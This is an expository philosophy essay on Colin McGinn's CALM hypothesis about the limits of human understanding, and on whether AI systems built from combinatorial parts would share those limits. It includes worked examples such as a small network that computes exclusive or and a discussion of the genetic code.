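# The CALM hypothesis and non-human minds: whether AI could understand what humans cannot

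## What the CALM hypothesis claims about human understanding

The CALM hypothesis is a conjecture about the limits of human reason. In *Problems in Philosophy*, Colin McGinn (1993) suggested that people understand a subject by breaking it into simple elements that combine according to laws, and that several old philosophical questions resist this treatment. If he is right, the limit may apply only to human brains, or to any system that builds its representations from reusable parts, including artificial neural networks. The difference matters because many people hope that advanced AI could settle questions that humans have not, such as what is right and wrong and what moral claims are.

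"CALM" stands for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". The hypothesis is McGinn's attempt to explain why transcendental naturalism, his larger view of philosophy, might be true.

### Transcendental naturalism

McGinn came to the view through the puzzle of how brains produce conscious experience, which nobody understands. Four years before the book, *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* had argued that some natural property of the brain must be responsible and that humans cannot form a concept of that property. McGinn called this cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory exactly when none of its ways of forming concepts could ever let it grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

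The same article gives a more instructive example, based on the theory of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, that every idea copies an earlier sense impression. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he asks the reader to imagine a mind that does work this way. Such a mind could never think of anything too small to perceive, so it could not understand atomic theory. It might still notice that salt dissolves and iron rusts, and wonder why. It would never find the answer, because a mind can be able to ask a question without being able to answer it.

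In the book McGinn extended the diagnosis, by his own account slowly and reluctantly, from consciousness to the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. He states transcendental naturalism in general terms, for a question Q and a being B. It is true of Q and B when three conditions hold together:

1. The subject-matter of Q is real. Q does not rest on a confusion or ask after something that does not exist.
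2. The subject-matter is natural. No miracle or supernatural entity comes into the answer.
3. The answer is out of B's reach.

Dropping one of McGinn's conditions gives a rival view. An ordinary optimist about science accepts that the subject is real and natural but thinks B can find the answer. Someone who thinks the subject is supernatural and beyond B holds something like the traditional theology of the soul. McGinn's less familiar view is that the subject is natural but B will never find the answer.

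Diana Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, splits the view into a metaphysical thesis (consciousness, say, is a natural phenomenon with a natural relation to the brain) and an epistemic thesis (humans cannot understand that relation). McGinn thinks the metaphysical thesis is close to undeniable for anyone who rejects miracles and accepts that consciousness exists. The epistemic thesis needs a separate argument, and the CALM hypothesis is part of it.

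### Problems, mysteries, illusions and issues

McGinn sorts the questions a being might face into four kinds. The contrast between problems and mysteries comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky.

A problem is a question that B can in principle answer. A mystery is a question about something just as natural, but B lacks the capacities needed to answer it. An illusion is a pseudo-question, or a question whose wording suggests a kind of answer that does not exist. An issue is a question, usually about what ought to be so, that creatures like B may dispute and that no scientific theory is suited to answer. McGinn gives ethics and politics as examples of issues, so he does not class moral questions as mysteries.

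Illusions and mysteries are easy to confuse, since both leave people arguing without result. In an illusion the question itself is at fault, while a mystery comes from the limits of whoever is asking, so a question is only ever a mystery for some kind of mind. Pérez gives the example of Thales' theorem in geometry, which is a mystery for a cockroach and a solvable problem for a human being. McGinn makes the same point by supposing that people lost the mental ability that lets them understand steam engines. Steam engines would then be a mystery to everyone, though the engines themselves would not have changed. In principle, one species could even find trivial what another finds impossible, and vice versa.

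He draws a deflationary conclusion about philosophy from this. If a question is a mystery, it feels profound because of a gap in people's own cognitive abilities, though they tend to assume that the depth is in its subject. Similarly, whether an object is invisible at night depends partly on the kind of eye looking at it.

### Bias and closure

McGinn distinguishes two theses about questions outside a mind's natural range. A bias thesis holds only that the mind's faculties slant away from certain questions, which makes those questions hard, while a closure thesis holds that the mind cannot answer them at all.

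The distinction is clearest on the picture of the mind that McGinn favors, in which the mind is a set of special-purpose modules, each with its own built-in principles. The human language module works only for languages with a certain kind of grammar. An adult who met a language of another kind might still work it out slowly, as a scientist works out a theory, by using a more general capacity for reasoning that makes up for the language module's bias. Closure follows only when the biases of all the faculties together rule the answer out. McGinn compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, on which a blade meant for one job can sometimes do another, though there are some jobs that none of the tools can do.

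So bias need not lead to closure, and closure does not obviously require bias. A single general-purpose learner without modules might still be closed to some questions because they are too complex for it. McGinn leaves much of his discussion neutral between the two theses, though he leans towards closure with modules as its cause. This neutrality is a problem because both theses predict long effort, little progress and bafflement, so a record of failure in philosophy cannot by itself show which is true.

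Closure also differs from ordinary ignorance. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry, two philosophers who reject McGinn's conclusion, give three conditions for it in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). First, the obstacle must lie in the inquiring mind. Nobody can observe what lies past the edge of the visible universe, but this isn't closure, because any observer in the same place would face the same limit. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, not a shortage of time or money. Third, it must be complete, meaning that the mind cannot produce the true theory at all.

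McGinn's parable of the continuous-thinkers illustrates how these ideas fit together. It describes intelligent beings who understand that there is empty space between a table and a chair but, because of a quirk of their concepts, cannot conceive of gaps inside an object. They ask how anyone can divide an object or squeeze it into a smaller volume. If the only correct answer is that objects consist of small parts with space between them, the continuous-thinkers will never find it, because their concepts are biased toward continuity.

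McGinn suggests that division and compression would puzzle these beings the way consciousness and free will puzzle human philosophers. Some would wonder whether material objects exist, and others would call divisibility a brute fact or a miracle. An outsider who knows elementary physics can see that neither response is necessary.

The parable establishes only a possibility. It works because the reader already has the answer that the continuous-thinkers lack, and can check it against the description of their minds. It also differs from the human case, because the answer they miss concerns small parts and their arrangement, which is the kind McGinn thinks humans are good at finding.

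### The CALM format

The claim that reason has limits would be stronger if it explained where they come from. Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have something like this for language. Their theory describes the principles common to all human grammars, which limit the languages a child can learn. McGinn wants a similar theory for reason. He admits that he has nothing remotely comparable to offer, and presents the CALM format as a first attempt.

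A CALM theory of a subject starts with a set of primitive elements and principles by which they combine into complexes. These principles fix definite relations among the complexes, called "lawlike mappings", which may hold at a single moment, as in the structure of a crystal, or from one moment to the next. Someone who understands the theory can see how each item in the domain depends on the others, and by what rule. The theory also accounts for novelty, since anything new in the domain is a new combination of old elements. McGinn names physics, linguistics and mathematics as the clear successes.

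In physics, the elements are bits of matter arranged in space. The arrangement of water molecules, for example, fully explains why ice floats. Each molecule in ice bonds to four neighbors, forming a lattice that holds the molecules farther apart than they are in the liquid. A given volume of ice therefore contains fewer molecules and weighs less than the same volume of water. Melting is intelligible in the same way, through laws that map the state of the molecules at one time to their state at a later time.

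In grammar, the elements are words, or the sounds that make up words. English has a rule that joins a noun phrase to a verb phrase to make "the dog chased the cat" or, from the same words, "the cat chased the dog". Another rule places a sentence after "Maria believes that". The result is also a sentence, so the rule can apply to its own output and produce endless sentences from a finite vocabulary. This is why a speaker can understand a sentence that nobody has said before.

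Geometry is the purest case of CALM, and McGinn suggests that the whole format may be geometrical thinking carried over to other subjects. For example, a polygon with *n* sides can be cut along diagonals into *n* − 2 triangles. The angles of each triangle add up to 180 degrees, so the angles of the polygon add up to (*n* − 2) × 180 degrees, or 720 for a hexagon. Someone who follows the cutting can see why the formula has to be correct.

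The CALM format is a standard for whether a theory is intelligible, which is separate from whether it is true or predicts well. McGinn applies it within the sciences too, writing that physical theories are unmysterious to the extent that they have a CALM interpretation. Quantum physics troubles people because, in certain respects, it lacks one. Newton's unease about gravity may have had the same source, since an attraction across empty space is not a rearrangement of parts. McGinn therefore separates puzzles, such as gravity, from mysteries, such as consciousness. Physicists had an adequate theory of gravity but still felt that something in it was odd, whereas he thinks people cannot even state an explanatory theory of consciousness. Much of the later dispute about his argument concerns the difference between having a theory that one can state and use and having one that also makes intuitive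 sense.

### Where the format breaks down

The CALM hypothesis is the conjecture that some questions have answers that do not fit the CALM format, and that human reason is stuck on them because it approaches everything in that format. McGinn's list of these questions covers consciousness, the self, meaning, free will, knowledge gained by reasoning alone, and knowledge gained from experience.

Consciousness is his model case. There is something it is like to feel pain or see red, in the phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous, but there is apparently nothing it is like for a nerve cell to fire. The problem is to explain how the first kind of state arises from the second. The CALM approach would treat this like the question of how water comes to be liquid. The properties of the liquid follow from the molecules and the ways they can combine, so anyone who understands the molecules can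 work out why water is liquid.

The same method explains many of the brain's higher functions by combining cells into circuits and their firings into patterns. But a pain does not seem to be a collection of firings in the way that a pool is a collection of molecules. However large and intricate the pattern, a description of it is still a description of firings. McGinn argues that it doesn't help to treat the elements as symbols in the brain, which form strings as words form sentences, because a string of symbols is no closer to being an experience than a pattern of firings is. He allows that experiences may have parts of their own, but combining those parts can't explain how neurons give rise to experience, because the parts already belong to the conscious level.

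McGinn's second clue concerns introspection. People can study a chair by sight and touch, from any side and distance, and so build up a rich conception of it. They can observe their own pain only through introspection, and only from one perspective. McGinn compares this to trying to learn the nature of a chair with one's eyes fixed two inches from one of its arms. It would not be surprising if introspection missed whatever property ties pain to the brain.

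None of this refutes the existing theories of consciousness, which McGinn sorts into four groups. Some reduce consciousness to something familiar, such as a brain state or a causal role. Others treat it as a basic feature of the world that has no explanation, appeal to God or an immaterial soul, or deny that it exists. McGinn thinks that each position collapses into the next and that philosophers keep moving among them because the correct theory is not one of the four. He surveys the positions briefly instead of refuting them, and acknowledges that he is writing for readers who already find all four unsatisfying. So far, he has given readers who accept one of them little reason to change their minds.

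The other topics follow the same pattern, with differences that matter:

- The self does not divide as the body does. Treating the two halves of the brain as detachable parts of a person leads to paradox. Treating the self as a bundle of mental states leaves it unclear what makes two states belong to the same bundle.
- Meaning fits the format in part. The meaning of a sentence depends on its words and how they combine, an idea that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, and McGinn counts this as real insight. What escapes is how the simplest words come to mean anything. The meaning of a word is not the sum of the occasions on which people have used it.
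- In free choice, desires incline a person without settling what the person will do. A decision is not a compound of the desires that came before it, nor does it follow from them by anything like the laws that govern moving bodies.
- Knowledge gained by reasoning alone, as in arithmetic, is hard to place because numbers have no location and cause nothing. Perception is much easier, since objects send signals through space to the senses.
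- Knowledge gained from experience fits the format at that first stage and then outruns it. A scientific theory goes beyond the data that support it, and no rearrangement of the data yields the theory.

In each case, something seems to emerge that was not in the ingredients. McGinn argues that human reason finds novelty transparent only when it comes from combination, and that these novelties are of some other kind. Theories of meaning and perception have partly succeeded, which narrows the claim. Often only one particular relation does not fit the CALM format, such as the relation between a word's meaning and the facts about its speakers, while ordinary theory can explain the rest of the subject.

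On McGinn's account, the difficulty of a question depends on how well its answer fits the mind asking it, rather than on how complex the subject is. Some simple things may therefore be impossibly hard for humans to understand. In *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn checked in June 2026, Robert Lawrence Kuhn reports that McGinn compared consciousness with language in 2025. Feeling and sight appeared early in evolution and do not need an especially elaborate brain, so by an engineer's measure consciousness should be easier to explain than language. Language is recent, intricate and confined to humans, yet people understand fairly well how it works because its basic property is the power to combine.

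### What kind of claim it is

McGinn asks readers to treat transcendental naturalism as a contender, not to believe it, and he concedes that a direct proof is impossible. To prove that a type of mind cannot solve a question, someone has to know the solution and compare it with that mind's powers. Humans can do this for dogs and small children but not for themselves, since a person who knew the solution would show that humans could solve the question.

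The remaining support for CALM is indirect. Evolved minds have strengths and weaknesses like any other product of evolution, so we should expect some blind spots. Philosophy also has a long record of failure, which McGinn described in 1989 as "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and the same diagnosis seems to fit half a dozen topics. McGinn calls CALM a large empirical hypothesis about the human mind that no crucial experiment could establish or refute, and in 1993 he compared it in this respect with the hypothesis of global warming. He thought it should be judged by general trends, tentative ideas about mechanism and relative plausibility.

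McGinn also asks us to imagine that in a million years the sciences have long been finished, but philosophers are still divided over the same questions in roughly the same proportions. He says everyone would surely then accept that the human mind is not suited to those questions. He predicts that philosophers will remain divided in this way, and concludes that this view of the mind is already the most reasonable one. The conditional is persuasive, but an optimist about philosophy would dispute the forecast, so whether readers accept the argument depends mostly on what they already expect.

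The scope is narrower than the book's title suggests. McGinn discusses a family of questions that mostly concern the mind, and leaves open whether others belong with them. The CALM hypothesis is also easier to refute than transcendental naturalism, the view it supports. Humans might be unable to understand the nature of consciousness for some reason unrelated to combination, in which case transcendental naturalism would be true and the CALM hypothesis false. An explanation that people fully understood, but that did not work by combining elements under laws, would count directly against the hypothesis without refuting transcendental naturalism.

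## What McGinn's account implies about other minds

McGinn defines mysteries relative to a kind of mind, so his account leaves room for minds that can answer the questions humans cannot. He describes several such minds in *Problems in Philosophy*. He also tries to explain why human reason has its limits. Whether AI would share those limits depends on which parts of his explanation apply to a machine.

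### Minds that find philosophy easy

McGinn uses "cognitive space" to mean the range of theories that a creature's mind can reach. Just as birds and fish can move in different places because their bodies differ, two species with different minds might be able to reach different theories, and they could make their discoveries in opposite orders. One species might work out the relation between mind and brain early, or perhaps even know the answer from childhood, while its physics lagged far behind.

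Near the end of the book, McGinn calls beings that have solved the mind-body problem "talented Martians". They might well find their solution rather trivial, and a human who came to share it might feel let down.

McGinn's most specific example is the puzzle of how anyone knows about numbers. He suspects that part of the trouble is that human concepts are so full of spatial content that people describe numbers mostly in negatives, as things outside space that have no causal powers. Beings "less spatially immersed" might have a positive conception of numbers and see easily how anyone knows about them. They might instead struggle to see, for instance, how anyone knows the shape of a nearby table, which people find fairly straightforward. McGinn refers here to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's thought experiment about beings whose whole world consists of sounds. McGinn thinks a lack of skill with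 spatial concepts would be enough to produce the reversal.

Like the continuous-thinkers, these beings show only that such minds are conceivable. McGinn also describes what better evidence would look like. He compares humans to people with a selective dyslexia who read most of the book of nature easily but stumble over certain combinations of letters and decide that those passages must be special. He writes that perhaps only meeting "normal readers" would fully convince people of their situation.

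An AI system that easily answered the old questions would be a reader of this kind. McGinn applies transcendental naturalism as a thesis about human minds, so AI success in philosophy would support it unless people then proved able to reach the answers themselves.

### Enhancement and its price

McGinn mostly writes as if philosophical knowledge were permanently out of human reach, but he is less strict in one passage. He says there that the correct theories might lie outside the area that reason is suited to, or at the far edge of what it can do. They might also be accessible only with "intellectual prostheses", or only after "substantial cerebral enhancement". It is unclear whether a mind that could reach an answer with a prosthesis is closed to that answer. Elsewhere he says that progress would mean "entirely reshaping the human mind", and that trying to solve a closed problem is like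 trying to "leap unaided to the moon". That comparison leaves room for solving the problem with aid, since people did reach the moon that way.

McGinn doesn't say what an intellectual prosthesis would be. Computer simulation is an obvious candidate. Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of an earlier book by McGinn, wrote that simulations had greatly enlarged the range of models researchers can investigate. A person who cannot think through the behavior of a million interacting parts can write the rules for one part, run the program and look at the result. But such a simulation is itself a combination of simple elements under rules, so if McGinn's diagnosis is right, it would extend the kind of thinking people are already good at rather than the kind they need.

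Enhancing the brain might change the kind of thinking people can do, but McGinn expects it to involve a serious loss. To gain the faculties that would make philosophy easy, people might have to give up what is distinctive in human nature, including their whole way of feeling and perceiving. He adds in a note that human art and personal relationships may owe their character to the same biases that make philosophy hard. If Satan offered the exchange, he thinks, people would be wise to hesitate. He gives no argument that the gain requires the loss, so this is a warning about a possibility. It also applies only to people who change themselves. Nobody would have to give up anything to create a separate machine with the missing faculty, although people might not be able to use its answers.

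### Serial, slow and sensory

Besides the CALM format, McGinn looks for other features of reason that would limit it, and he traces three of them to the fact that reasoning is conscious:

- It is serial. A person can concentrate on roughly one problem at a time, although the brain itself does an enormous amount of work in parallel.
- It is slow, compared both with computers and with the brain's own perceptual systems.
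- It is sensory. Conscious thought and perception share the same medium, so reason loses its grip when it has to go against how the world appears. Since the world appears spread out in space, thought is spatial too.

McGinn says an information-processing system need not have any of these features, so it makes sense to ask which of them current AI models have.

Most current language models are only partly serial. They are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of their input at once, then write their answers one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. Models that reason at length before answering do much of their work in this serial way. Developers can also run many copies at once on different parts of a problem, which no single human mind can do.

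Computers are clearly not limited by human slowness. McGinn's example is the four-color theorem, the theorem that four colors are enough to color any flat map without giving neighboring regions the same color. Its proof requires checking a very large number of cases, and he notes that such computer proofs would take humans decades.

Being serial and slow could make philosophy hard, and could perhaps stop anyone from seeing a long argument as a whole, but neither would put the true theory out of reach, as closure requires. A serial machine can carry out any computation that a finite parallel machine can, given enough time and storage, and people can extend their narrow attention with pencil and paper. If any of the three features produces closure, it is most likely the sensory one.

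The sensory feature is also the hardest to assess in a machine. A language model has no body and can learn from text alone, though many current models also train on images and sound. People wrote that text, and they describe even abstract matters in spatial terms, such as when they say that prices rise, that conclusions follow from premises, or that one number is close to another. A model that learned its concepts from such writing could inherit the human bias toward spatial concepts without seeing anything. Lacking eyes therefore does not by itself make a model one of McGinn's less spatial beings.

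Although McGinn derives all three features from consciousness, his question can be investigated without settling whether AI is conscious, because anyone can examine how a model works without knowing whether it feels anything. Nagel is sure that today's systems are not conscious, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What is it like to be Thomas Nagel?* (2026). The Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland argues in SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher* that nobody can tell, and that a reliable test may never arrive.

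McGinn also estimates what a mind can do by asking what it is for. For an evolved organ, he looks to its biological function, and for a machine, to its designer's plans. He thinks reason evolved to make behavior flexible. A creature with beliefs can revise them, while a fly keeps hitting the window pane. But a mind can be very good at revising its beliefs and still be able to form only a narrow range of them.

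The usual reply is that philosophical ability, like scientific ability, arose as a by-product. McGinn finds this too easy. If a burrowing animal evolved a limited ability to reason to help it get around its tunnels, nobody would expect it to understand the lives of birds as a side effect. He can at least sketch how an everyday awareness of matter in space grew into physical theory, but he sees no similar way to get from everyday awareness to a theory of consciousness or free will.

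Developers train language models to continue human writing, and then to give answers that score well. This second stage works best when someone can check the answers. Any insight into consciousness would be a by-product of this training, so an optimist about AI also has to explain how the skills it rewards would extend that far.

### McGinn on AI

McGinn has said little directly about whether AI could understand what humans cannot. In *brief encounter with the mysterian*, an interview for 3:AM Magazine from about 2012, Richard Marshall asked him whether machines would ever be smarter than people. McGinn answered that many already were, "at dumb things", and did not discuss whether a smarter machine might explain consciousness.

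In 2026, McGinn replied to a reader who had commented on his blog post *Mysterian News* that AI might one day solve the mind-body problem even if people never do. McGinn said he would not rule it out, because AI lacks the cognitive biases of sensory beings. He added that people might not be able to understand AI's solution, even though it would be correct.

The reply agrees with his other recent writing. Kuhn quotes a 2026 post in which McGinn calls the mystery of consciousness "a bug in the human cognitive system", comparable to back pain. A machine with a different design need not have the same bug. But his reason for hope concerns only the senses, and that may not be enough. In 1993 he suggested that spatial awareness is quite possibly what makes people so good at combinatorial thinking. Even if humans acquired the habit that way, there are other ways to acquire it. An ordinary computer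 program combines symbols under rules and has no senses. So a machine could be free of the sensory bias and still approach everything in the CALM format.

McGinn also allows that some questions might be unanswerable by any mind. He writes in a note in the 1993 book that this would be a fact about minds and would not make the subject supernatural. In another note, he says that some problems might be too hard for every mind even if all minds were built alike. His account therefore implies only that human failure to answer a question is poor evidence that all other minds would fail, not that a better mind exists.

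### Answers already in the brain and the genes

The chapter that explains reason's limits ends with a surprising proposal. McGinn argues that something may already contain the answers to these philosophical questions, and that it is inside every human being. He calls the background view epistemic pluralism. Reason is one of several systems that carry information, and each system has its own strengths. The argument goes roughly like this:

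1. A state can represent something without being conscious.
2. Different systems in the same organism can represent different things, so a question may be a mystery for one and not for another.
3. If a system reliably does a job that depends on certain information, it probably contains that information.
4. The brain regulates its own conscious states, and the genes build conscious brains.
5. The brain and the genes therefore probably contain information about how matter produces consciousness, even if conscious reason cannot get at it.

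Many philosophers and psychologists now accept the first premise. In a London Review of Books review, *The Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor credited Freud with making it plausible and thought later work in linguistics and cognitive psychology had vindicated it. Language also supports the second premise. Every speaker follows rules of grammar that linguists struggle to write down, so the language faculty represents something that linguists have yet to work out by conscious reasoning.

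McGinn's argument about the brain is based on how it regulates itself. The brain puts a person to sleep, makes an injury hurt and recovers lost mental functions after damage. He thinks it could do this best with a theory of its own workings that covers experience as well as neurons. The brain has its own limits, but they need not match those of reason, and consciousness might be no harder for it to deal with than dehydration.

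The genes do even more, since they direct the construction of the whole system in every generation. Unlike beliefs, they are also extremely rigid, because nothing an organism learns changes the instructions it passes on. McGinn takes talk of genetic information literally and says that the genes "know" how to build a conscious being, meaning only that they represent it effectively.

McGinn concludes that solving these problems may not require a godlike intelligence, since the genes are ordinary molecules. On his account, people lack a system free of the constraints that come with conscious reason. If he is right, that is encouraging for AI, because a machine might be such a system.

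### A recipe or a theory

The third premise is the weak point. A baker can follow a recipe without knowing why yeast makes dough rise, because the recipe contains everything needed to make the loaf but doesn't explain why the steps work. Instructions for building a conscious brain might likewise be complete without explaining consciousness.

McGinn anticipates the objection in a note. He says he means that the brain contains a theory, in symbols, of the machinery that produces mental states, since it would be a truism to say only that it contains the machinery. His example is a monitoring unit that signals the pain centers to switch to fresh nerve fibers when the current ones tire. But the unit could do this by following a simple rule, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room warm without any theory of heat. It doesn't need to represent why the activity of any fiber hurts.

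In the case of the genes, McGinn asks whether they represent only proteins or also the hearts, kidneys and pains that result. He prefers the more generous reading, for several reasons:

- A beaver represents what it builds as a dam, not just as an arrangement of sticks.
- The function of a piece of genetic material is to produce a certain kind of organ, since that is what natural selection favored it for, and he holds that content depends on function.
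- Different physical structures can make up the same kind of organ, so biologists would miss general truths if they described the genes only in terms of proteins.
- He also finds the richer description more natural and convenient.

He extends this to grammar. He admits that genes could produce a language faculty by specifying only biochemical structures, but he thinks it more natural to say that they represent the grammar itself.

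These reasons are insufficient. McGinn concedes that the organ will appear on either reading, because the right proteins in the right arrangement guarantee the rest. So the genes' success in building conscious brains is equally likely on both readings and is not evidence for the richer one. Even if a gene did represent pain as pain, that representation would be a label attached to a set of instructions. It would not explain why following the instructions results in pain, which is the mind-body problem.

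A gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, but not the physical laws by which the chain folds into its working shape. Natural selection kept the sequences that happened to work. If consciousness arises in a similar way, through laws that operate whenever the right structure exists, the genome could omit those laws too. McGinn presents his proposal as a possibility, and it remains one, but the evidence he offers for it is weak.

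### The genetic code is combinatorial

McGinn's proposal has a consequence that he does not draw. DNA is a string of four chemical bases. In the parts that code for proteins, the cell reads the bases in groups of three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets. Sixty-one of them each stand for one of 20 amino acids, and the other three mark where the protein ends. The order of the triplets determines the order of the amino acids. Most of the genome does not code for proteins, but the stretches that switch genes on and off are strings of the same four bases.

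The genome has the form of a CALM system, so if genes hold the solution to the mind-body problem, a combinatorial code can hold it. The human genome has about three billion bases. Each base is one of four types and takes two bits to store, so the whole sequence fits in about 750 megabytes, and anyone can download it. On McGinn's proposal, people would then already have a complete copy of the solution but be unable to understand it.

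McGinn's description of the brain supports the same conclusion. He supposes that the brain may have an internal language with terms for its own states, and that if someone set out the brain's theory as axioms, the answers to philosophical problems might be among its simpler theorems. Elsewhere he calls deriving theorems from axioms typical of mathematics, one of his model CALM subjects.

McGinn could reply that the genetic string means nothing without the cell that reads it. That is true, but the cell is also an arrangement of molecules, and he lists biology among the subjects that suit the CALM format. A better reply is that the code is combinatorial while the fact it represents, the link between brain and experience, is not. But if a combinatorial code can represent a non-combinatorial fact, then the combinatorial character of human thought is not enough to explain why people are closed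 to that fact, and the same character would not be enough to close an AI system to it.

McGinn can avoid the problem by accepting that the genes contain only a recipe rather than a theory. The genetic code would then be no evidence that a combinatorial system can hold the answer. But his case that some existing system has escaped the human limit would depend on the brain's supposed theory of itself, for which he has offered no better evidence.

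## What would have to be combinatorial for closure to follow

If the genetic code could hold an answer that people cannot reach, then being combinatorial does not by itself close a system to anything. It matters what exactly is combinatorial. In a mind, it could be any of these:

- The parts the mind consists of. A brain consists of neurons, and a computer consists of switches.
- The representations it uses. A sentence, for example, consists of words.
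- The explanations it finds intelligible. The molecular explanation of why ice floats is an example.

McGinn's conjecture is about explanations. He introduces CALM as a "mode of thought" and doesn't derive it from what brains are made of. Neural networks consist of simple units combined under rules, but it doesn't follow that they are confined to CALM theories, and a network small enough to check by hand shows why.

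### A network that computes "exactly one"

Take two inputs, x and y, each of which is either 0 or 1. The network should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output it has two "hidden" units:

h1 = max(0, x + y)

h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Each hidden unit adds up its inputs, with or without a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero.

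| x | y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with zero can't compute exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when w1·x + w2·y + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It has to output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b is zero or less. It has to output 1 when only one input is 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b are both positive, and so is their sum, w1 + w2 + 2b. Since b is zero or less, w1 + w2 + b is at least as large as that sum, so it is positive too. The unit therefore outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but exclusive or requires 0.

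The hidden units get around this by changing the description of the inputs. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of university course notes on neural networks, says they move the inputs into a new coordinate system where the cases are separable. With enough hidden units, one such layer can compute whether any number of inputs contains an odd number of 1s. For three inputs, it is enough to replace x + y with x + y + z in both hidden units, add h3 = max(0, x + y + z − 2), and make the output h1 − 2·h2 + 2·h3. One layer with enough hidden units can also approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. According to the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a designer only needs to find the right general family of functions, and training then sets the numbers.

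The little network fits the CALM format perfectly. It has elements and rules, and anyone who reads the table can see why the output is right. But a person is giving that explanation, and the network itself doesn't explain or understand anything. A system with billions of such units might produce explanations, but we can't tell what kind from the arithmetic of one unit.

Brains with the same kind of parts can differ a great deal in what they can think about. Roughly speaking, neurons in both chimpanzees and humans add up the signals they receive and fire if the total is high enough. McGinn thinks that chimpanzees share people's common-sense knowledge of other minds but lack the reflective ability to be puzzled by it. His talented Martians, who have solved the mind-body problem, would presumably also consist of matter, since he rejects the supernatural, and matter is one of his models of a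 CALM subject. If combinatorial parts were enough for closure, there could be no such Martians.

None of this shows that a large network could explain consciousness. It only removes one argument that it couldn't.

### Combinatorial representations

An argument that starts from representations looks stronger, because the way a mind represents things limits what it can think. Imagine a language whose only words are "step", "left" and "right". It can describe infinitely many walks but no colors. Its speakers would be closed to facts about color because of their vocabulary. Adding the word "red" would help them without changing how they combine words.

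Combinatorial sentences can also state theories that are not combinatorial. "Consciousness is a basic fact that nothing explains" consists of ordinary words in a grammatical order, yet the theory it states has no elements and no rules for combining them. McGinn describes several such theories in plain English, and his readers can follow what each one claims. So people could be closed to the true theory of consciousness in two ways. They might lack a concept needed to state it, or they might be able to state it but find it unintelligible. The CALM hypothesis directly concerns only the second.

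Optimists sometimes make the opposite mistake, forgetting that endless combinations can still leave something out, as the language of walks does. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that people extend their minds with writing, mathematics, computers and one another, and that this collection of devices is "combinatorial and open-ended". On their view, McGinn would therefore have to show that no possible combination of devices could bring people any closer to an answer. Their case also needs some evidence that the vocabulary can grow.

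Alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains had evolved among medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has barely changed since then. It is debatable whether this took new basic concepts or only new combinations of old ones. Complex numbers, which quantum physics relies on, seemed like a new kind of thing, but mathematicians can define one as a pair of ordinary numbers with a special rule for multiplication. Either way, the concepts people start with are a poor guide to what they can eventually understand.

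### How much counts as CALM

That leaves explanations. An argument from the CALM hypothesis to closure needs three premises:

1. The true explanation of consciousness is not a CALM explanation.
2. Human reason finds only CALM explanations intelligible.
3. A mind cannot reach an explanation that it does not find intelligible.

"CALM" has to mean the same thing in the premise about consciousness as in the premise about human reason. McGinn says he states the idea in an "intentionally abstract way", and his statement allows more than one reading.

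On a wide reading, a theory is CALM if it has elements and rules that map some arrangements of them onto others. McGinn encourages this reading when he counts number theory and set theory as CALM because mappings and functional relations are so common in them. But this reading makes every computable theory CALM, because a computer stores a theory as a string of symbols and works out its consequences by applying rules to such strings. If neuroscientists had a formula that took a complete description of a brain and always returned a correct description of what its owner was feeling, that formula would be a lawlike mapping defined on combinations of elements, so consciousness would have a CALM theory. Consciousness could lack one only if no computer could state and work with its theory, and then an AI system running on a computer would be no better able to understand consciousness than people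 are. McGinn gives no reason to believe that a theory of consciousness would be beyond every computer.

He would not accept the formula as a solution anyway, because it would not show why a given pattern of activity hurts. He wants a CALM theory to have "transparent relations of composition", which let people see how one thing comes from another. This suggests a narrow reading, on which a theory is CALM if its workings are transparent to human intuition. On that reading, the limit is a fact about human psychology, and a machine with different intuitions, or none, need not share it. The premise about human reason also becomes nearly empty, since it amounts to little more than the claim that people can understand what is transparent to them.

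A third reading avoids both problems. A theory is CALM if the properties of a whole follow from the properties of its parts and their arrangement, whether or not anyone finds this obvious. This fits McGinn's examples best, and it differs from the reading based on intuition. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. It is combinatorial on this reading even though nobody can picture it, and its corners and edges are easy to count. Each corner is a list of four coordinates, each 0 or 1, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner, and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

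If CALM means composition in this sense, the premise about human reason is a substantial claim that examples could refute. We also can't draw conclusions about a machine from it without empirical evidence of what kinds of explanation that machine can use. The fact that the machine computes doesn't settle which kinds it can use.

### What a non-CALM explanation could be

McGinn offers no example of an explanation that would answer one of his closed questions. He says that the methods of a being who could answer them might be inconceivable to people "even in rough outline". So his idea of the missing explanation is mostly negative. It would be natural and correct, and would not work by combination.

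Boudry and colleagues think McGinn's position is paradoxical, because being sure that people will never explain consciousness would take more knowledge of it than his view allows. McGinn conceded in 1993 that he had no direct proof, so the objection applies mainly to his more confident statements, such as his remark in 2000 that human intelligence will never unravel the mystery. But even a conjecture needs some positive content, and it would help to know whether people understand any explanation that is not compositional.

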